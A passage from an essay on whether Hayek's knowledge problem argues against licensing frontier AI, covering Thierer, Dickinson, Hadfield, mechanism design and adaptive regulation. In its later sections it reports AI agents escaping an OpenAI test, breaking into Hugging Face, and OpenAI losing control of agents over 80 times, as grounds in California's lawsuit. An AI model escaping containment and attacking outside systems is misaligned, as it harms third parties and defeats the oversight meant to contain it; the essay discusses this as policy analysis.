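Not every Mercatus writer rejected special rules for frontier models. Dean Ball, who wrote about AI there before joining the White House as an adviser in 2025, opposed SB 1047 and wrote an essay with Thierer against state AI regulation. But in October 2024 Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* in *Time*. They wanted leading developers to tell the public when their models reached major new capabilities, and whistleblowers to be protected. Someone who accepts the argument from ignorance can support such measures more easily than a licence, because the measures don't stop experiments and they give outsiders some of the knowledge that outsiders lack.

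The fullest recent use of Hayek came from outside Mercatus, in Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 article in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*. Dickinson argues that old, general law, such as the rules on negligence, fraud and contract, can handle new technology better than statutes written for it. One part, "AI's Knowledge-Problem Paradox", builds directly on Hayek's papers of 1937 and 1945.

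Dickinson begins with driverless cars. To write the best possible rules for them, legislators would need technical information about sensors and software, which is hard to get but obtainable. They would also need to know how drivers behave in different towns, what the roads and weather are like, how much risk each person will tolerate and how each would trade safety against convenience. People have never written most of this down, and some of it does not exist until they have to choose. Dickinson gives the example of buying fire insurance for a new house, when even he did not know how much cover he would want until he had to decide.

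AI and big data let governments collect more and better information than ever, but governments still can't get the information they would need to write the best rules, because even a more powerful model can't be used to find preferences that people haven't formed yet. Hayek made a similar point about computers in 1974.

Dickinson then points out that scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is good for people, after at least a century of interest in the question. In 2025 a draft federal report linked even one drink a day to a higher risk of liver cirrhosis and various cancers. The same year a National Academies review associated moderate drinking with more breast cancer but fewer deaths overall. He asks how legislators can write wise rules for generative AI if experts can't settle this. A law against deceptive political deepfakes might also discourage good parody, and no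 one knows whether the gain outweighs the loss. People would have to obey such a law even if the guess behind it was wrong.

The alcohol example supports Dickinson less than it seems to. Scientists disagree about the effects of a daily glass of wine, but governments still have good reason to ban drunk driving and sales to children. Those laws don't require anyone to know the ideal amount of drinking for each person. Dickinson's argument is strong against legislators who claim to have found the best balance of every harm and benefit, but most safety laws need only do more good than harm. If no one knows whether a deepfake law meets that lower standard, the burden of proof has to be assigned on other grounds.

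Dickinson prefers judge-made law, in which courts wait until someone has been hurt, hear the facts of that case and adjust an old principle to fit. This requires less foresight, but a judge who decides whether a company took reasonable care must still weigh risks against precautions, often with help from the same experts a legislature would call. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025), Dickinson and Frazier argued that rushing to regulate tools such as AI companions cuts short the period in which society learns about them. How much that matters depends on what happens to people during that period.

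Jeffrey Depp of the Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group, went further in *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* (2026). He draws on Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, another Austrian critic of planning, to argue that innovation will always be uncertain, even with better data. In the opening, published by the International Center for Law & Economics, he argues that the dispute between Washington and the states is the wrong question because neither has the knowledge to regulate AI effectively. His position is more consistent than the 2025 moratorium bill, which would have restrained only the states.

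According to a summary of the essay, it does not call for a regulatory vacuum. But Depp's companion piece, *Only Markets Can Regulate AI*, relies on market discipline, since users abandon products that fail them and companies care about their reputations. Market discipline works well when the person harmed is the customer, but badly when a satisfied customer uses an AI system to defraud someone else. Hayek himself wanted direct regulation for harms of that kind, such as factory smoke.

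### Licensing without a licensing law

In 2026 licensing became a prospect again, under a president who had promised to leave AI alone. Dean Ball, by then at the Foundation for American Innovation, discussed on a podcast in May how Anthropic's Mythos model had changed the administration's attitude to AI risk (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*). Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only once they had been "proven safe", like drugs approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

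Chilson and Thierer replied in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. Their leading example was propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The agency took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. They cited estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. People blame officials when an approved drug harms someone, but rarely for deaths that earlier approval would have prevented, so officials err towards caution.

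This argument about incentives is stronger than the argument from ignorance because decades of evidence support it, but it is harder to apply to AI. Researchers can estimate the harm done by delaying propranolol because they now know what the drug does. Chilson and Thierer say that holding back a frontier model could do even more harm. That may be true, but it is a forecast about a technology whose uses they call infinite. They also contrast AI models, which come and go in 10 to 15 months, with drugs, which take 10 to 15 years. The drug figure runs from discovery to registration, so it includes years of laboratory work and does not measure how long the FDA takes.

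They accepted some government involvement, including voluntary testing, shared standards and a rapid response to concrete threats. They also thought it reasonable for people who defend computer networks to get powerful models early.

The executive order that followed in June was voluntary on paper. It called for a framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*, an earlier draft had also ruled out mandatory licensing, but Trump cancelled it an hour before he was due to sign, on the grounds that it might slow innovation.

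The administration also used a compulsory power. On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone. The department's letter gave no specific national security reason, according to Anthropic's account in the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Two weeks later the department let listed trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), and both models were available again on 1 July. OpenAI delayed the full release of its next model, GPT-5.6, after a request from the White House.

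In October the legal publication Lawfare ran *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which called the result a licensing system in practice. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, had made much the same complaint in July. Nobody outside the government knew what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough.

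Chilson and Thierer had responded within two days of the June order to Anthropic. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, they warned that arbitrary and unexplained export controls would lead companies to hold back new models, and that the government now had a precedent for blocking a release and requiring a licence. Their main complaint, that companies could not tell when or why the government would act, is closer to Hayek's demand for general rules known in advance than to his Nobel lecture. By that standard, a published licensing law could be better than an unpublished one, and the post's title suggests that they recognised this.

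Members of Congress have since proposed to require approval by law. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman condemned it in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), warning first of the danger to economic growth, national security and free speech. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Thierer predicted in the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) that the new Congress would probably not pass a comprehensive AI law and that the states would keep adding their own.

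A narrower bill from Senator Adam Schiff, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. It was one of three major proposals for frontier AI before Congress in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and none had become law. A statute that met Hayek's conditions for licences would answer most of the complaint about arbitrary power but not the complaint about delay. The officials who wrote its safety criteria would also still have to decide in advance which dangers to test for.

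## How critics answer the argument from ignorance

Most critics of Thierer's argument accept his premise that nobody can foresee how people will use a new technology or how it will go wrong, but they deny that the law should therefore leave developers free by default. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) address Thierer by name in *Radical Optionality* (2026). Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser criticize "Silicon Valley libertarians", and the economist Daron Acemoglu answers people who cite Hayek against regulation of every kind. Other critics answer the argument in general, and two who engage closely with Hayek take their main example from electric car charging.

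### Rules that can change

In *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation*, published on the Yale regulation blog Notice & Comment, Lynne Kiesling and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee of Northwestern University separate Hayek's two kinds of ignorance: an agency may lack knowledge that others have, or knowledge that nobody has yet. Inviting public comments on a draft rule, as American agencies usually must, helps only with the first kind. How companies will respond to the rule is an example of the second. Kiesling and Lee conclude that ignorance should shape how agencies write rules but is no reason to do nothing, because an agency that waited for certainty would never act. They favour adaptive regulation, which uses rules with expiry dates, pilot programmes, and "sandboxes" in which companies try out products under supervision.

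Some critics compare how three states handle electric vehicle charging. California divides the building of charging stations between utilities and private operators. Florida let utilities build networks at their customers' expense, then reversed course in 2024 over concerns about competition. Texas generally bars utilities from owning public chargers. None of the three assumed it had the right answer, and other states can now compare the results. Thierer's moratorium would have prevented many such comparisons for AI.

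Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser make a similar case about AI itself in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, February 2026). They compare waiting until AI's problems are clear to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up. Waiting is still a decision, and it affects how the technology develops. They also reject the idea that a government gets only one chance to regulate. In the early days of steam trains, they write, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the greater danger of exploding boilers. Thierer could cite the same story as an example of rules that cover imaginary harms and miss real ones. Whether it supports him depends on how quickly the authorities could correct their mistake.

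*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (Rowell and Wiener, 2026) likewise recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, but points to two complications. Some technologies carry a small chance of an extreme outcome, so regulators should work through possible disasters before one happens. Companies may also evade a rule or campaign against it, so governments should prepare to cope with harm as well as prevent it.

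The best answer on Thierer's side is that governments seldom revise their rules. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser concede this, noting that agreement on a rule is hard to reach and that institutions prefer stability. California's vetoed SB 1047 shows how quickly a rule can go out of date. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, as Winter and Bullock recount, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments but is still far below the threshold, and changing the threshold would have taken a new law. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, which is faster but gives more power to unelected officials.

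The EU revised its AI Act before all of it had come into force, but this is poor evidence that governments learn from experience. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser note that observers saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the decision. Giving a rule an expiry date would help, because the rule would lapse unless lawmakers renewed it, though this would not bring back a company that had failed while the rule was in force.

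The International Center for Law & Economics argues that regulators should hold back because information has "option value", meaning that a regulator who waits can decide later, knowing more. This is a sound reason for delay if the regulator can still act later. It is a weaker reason for delaying a check on something irreversible, such as publishing a model that anyone can download and keep.

The objection that new rules are hard to repeal also applies to Thierer's own proposal. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, and Winter and Bullock argue that a broad ban on state AI laws would probably stay in place without any federal law to follow it.

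### Rules that gather knowledge

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, concludes that most of what governments know about AI is what companies have chosen to tell them. A government can buy a car and crash it to see what happens, she argues, but it can't rebuild a frontier model, and trade secrets and confidentiality agreements hide how companies make one. Knowledge of how to make these models is an unusual form of Hayek's dispersed knowledge, since a handful of companies hold it and prices don't reveal it to anyone else.

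Her remedy is registration, which she first proposed in 2023 with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would confidentially describe to the government the model's size, its training data, the tests the developer has run, and the model's known abilities and risks. The model would not have to pass any test, so Thierer's objection that prior approval stops experiments has little force against this basic form of registration.

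However, Hadfield would also make business customers check that a model is registered, so that the government could halt its use by suspending the registration. She calls this an "off-switch". Registration would then work much like a licence that every developer receives automatically but can lose. Unless the law stated the grounds for suspension in advance, officials would have much the same power that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026.

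Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have a second proposal, which they call regulatory markets. The government would set a required outcome, such as that a model must not make it easier to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Licensed private regulators would compete to devise the tests, and each developer would choose a regulator. Hayek saw competition as a way of discovering things, and this proposal applies that idea to regulation. Developers might choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to measure whether each regulator achieved the outcome. Hadfield admits that there is no established science for doing so.

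Thierer's side can find its best reply in a Stanford analysis that has Cuéllar among its co-authors. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were feasible. They warn that:

- disclosure rules may demand information that nobody can collect
- the criteria for registration may not track risk
- licensing needs standards that make sense whatever the model is used for, and these are hard to define

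A regulator must already know something to ask useful questions, and it needs staff who can judge the answers. Guha and colleagues oppose a new super-agency, as Thierer does, but they still want developers to report harmful events.

Such reports can tell regulators about failures that nobody knew of when the model was registered. In July 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI disclosed the events to the EU's AI Office as well as to the public, but warns that the EU's reporting duty has important limits. Any such duty is limited because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to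 KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster.

### Getting companies to reveal what they know

Companies may also notice a risk and play it down. Roland Fryer, a Harvard economist, addresses this problem in *The Economics of Regulating AI*. He is hardly an opponent of Thierer, since he thinks existing AI laws do harm. He reports that companies he works with have dropped hiring algorithms because the legal risk was too great, even though the algorithms chose people more on merit than human managers did. According to a summary of the article, *WSJ Opinion*, he objects that uniform rules produce paperwork without revealing anything. He instead proposes mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set terms under which people do best by acting on what they privately know.

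The classic application to regulation is a 1982 paper by David Baron and Roger Myerson. A regulator sets the price that a monopoly may charge but can't observe the monopoly's costs. If the regulator simply asks, the company will exaggerate its costs to get a higher price. Baron and Myerson's regulator instead publishes a schedule that attaches a price and a subsidy to every cost the company might report. A company that reports a high cost may charge more, but it sells less and gets a smaller subsidy. With the right schedule, telling the truth is the company's most profitable choice. In a simple version of the model, the price for a company with unit cost *c* is

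*p*(*c*) = *c* + (1 − *a*) × *F*(*c*) / *f*(*c*)

Here *F*(*c*) is the probability that the cost is *c* or lower, *f*(*c*) is the corresponding probability density, and *a* is the weight the regulator gives to the company's profit compared with consumers' gains. To get companies to report their costs honestly, the regulator lets those with low costs keep some extra profit, and when *a* is below 1, customers of companies with higher costs pay more than the product costs to make.

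An invented example shows how this might work for AI. Suppose a developer can either pay $4 million for outside testing or post a $200 million bond, which it loses if its model causes serious harm. A developer that privately puts the chance of harm at 1 percent expects to lose $2 million on the bond, so it will choose the bond. One that puts the chance at 5 percent expects to lose $10 million, so it will pay for the testing. The regulator learns something about each model from the developer's choice, without having to estimate the risk first.

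But the regulator learns only what the developer believes, and an overconfident developer will post the bond in good faith. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that taxes on harm fall short for a related reason, which is that developers differ in their beliefs about risk and the regulator can't observe those beliefs. In their model, the best policy is for the regulator to choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, and after a trial to release or withdraw the system based on the results. Systems sent to trial therefore need approval in advance, with the delays that Thierer objects to.

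Thierer's side also has a good answer to Baron and Myerson, based on what their formula assumes. The regulator in their model doesn't know the company's cost, but does know how likely each possible cost is and how much customers will buy at each price. Nobody has comparable figures for the dangers of a new AI model. A rough menu might still be better than a uniform rule, but the proof that a menu is the best policy no longer applies.

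### Companies as central planners

In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the MIT economist Acemoglu asks whether Hayek's argument favours the AI companies. He first rejects the idea that AI could make central planning work. Planners would still lack knowledge that people create only as they adapt to change, and concentrated power would be dangerous even if the calculations were right. He points out that Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to take as much grain as possible.

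Acemoglu then applies the same worry to business. Hayek wanted decisions to rest with people who know the local circumstances, but Google and Microsoft, which Acemoglu saw as leading AI development, centralize information. A large share of humanity might one day get its information from the same model. Acemoglu concludes that people who want decentralization may have to embrace regulation to get it. Hayek would have recognized the concern, since in the 1945 essay he described monopoly as a halfway house between central planning and competition.

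One answer is that a company can't force anyone to use its model, whereas Hayek's planner gives orders. Customers can also leave, and DeepSeek's success suggests that Google and Microsoft were less secure than they looked in 2023. Another answer is that some proposals for regulating AI could protect powerful incumbents, as Guha and colleagues warn, and a costly licence is an obvious candidate. Acemoglu's point is therefore a better argument for competition policy than for approving models in advance.

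It does, however, weaken Thierer's case for trial and error. Hayek's tin users made separate decisions, so one manufacturer's mistake did not spread to the rest. If thousands of businesses rely on the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once, with no competitor doing something different that they could learn from.

### Errors that nobody can undo

Trial and error works only if people can recover from the errors. Winter and Bullock make this point against Thierer using the example of nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone thinks private individuals should be free to buy. They expect that a transformative AI would have military uses, perhaps as important as those of nuclear fission, and would need some government control. They think people who would leave AI to the market usually assume, at least tacitly, that it will not become that powerful. That assumption is a forecast too,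 and Thierer's first step gives no reason to trust it more than the opposite forecast.

The size of the possible loss can matter more than its exact probability. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing harm, and a check that costs $5 million would halve that chance.

| Loss if the harm occurs | Expected loss without the check | Expected saving from the check | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
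| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 5 |

With a loss of 10, the check is a waste of money, because even a perfect one would save only 0.1. With a loss of 10,000, it saves ten times what it costs, and would break even if it prevented 5 percent of cases. The version of Thierer's exception for catastrophic harm that requires harm to be "highly probable" would rule out the check in both cases.

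Ignorance still matters in the second case. The cost of 5 may leave out unforeseen benefits that the check delays or prevents. If the true cost were above 100, even a perfect check would not be worth having. The check might also fail to prevent even one case in twenty, or make matters worse by driving the work to less careful developers. For large losses, then, the dispute is about whether regulators can prevent at least that share of cases at a reasonable cost. They need some evidence that the check works, but not proof that it is the ideal rule.

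Winter and Bullock themselves give many of the reasons to doubt regulation. They think governments have been terrible at predicting technology, and cite a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They believe that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by prolonging people's exposure to air pollution. Restrictions in democracies might not make a catastrophe less likely if authoritarian states continued the research, and powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a war.

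For these reasons they oppose both a licensing system like the FDA's and waiting. They argue that governments should prepare to regulate because hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, and a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably start too late. Meanwhile, they want reporting duties, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs. They estimate that the reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

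Thierer could object that officials who have the means to regulate will be tempted to use them. Winter and Bullock accept this as a real danger and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They are less convincing when they argue for spending almost any amount of money on the grounds that even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the cost. With stakes as high as they assume, that reasoning would justify nearly any programme, including many that achieve nothing.

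### What a court has to decide

Thierer would let the courts deal with harm when it occurs instead of making rules in advance. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, without proper oversight, in an environment with known kinds of weakness. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

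The case shows that lawsuits still require a judgment about what people could have foreseen. If nobody can foresee how AI will go wrong, OpenAI has a good excuse, and the courts offer less of a remedy than Thierer's argument requires. If OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, a regulator with the same information might have foreseen it too. OpenAI's reply weakens its excuse, since a problem that every major laboratory has identified is hard to call unforeseeable.

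Hayek's idea of pattern prediction helps answer this argument. It was enough to expect that models skilled at hacking, running with their safeguards removed, might break out of a weak enclosure, without predicting that the agents would attack Hugging Face in July. In negligence cases, courts similarly tend to ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not its exact course. California is suing under its public nuisance and unfair competition laws, so the legal test may differ. But a prediction of the kind of harm could also support a rule made in advance, such as a requirement to isolate and monitor hacking tests.

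As Dickinson stresses, a court has the advantage of hearing the facts of something that has already happened. But hindsight can mislead, because an accident looks more predictable once it has occurred. Besides civil penalties, California is seeking an order that OpenAI change its practices, and a judge who granted it would have to decide which safeguards are adequate for models that OpenAI has not built yet.

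The court also has to get the facts. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state alleges OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, a court remedy meant to replace rules made in advance may itself need such a rule, requiring companies to keep records of these incidents and hand them over.
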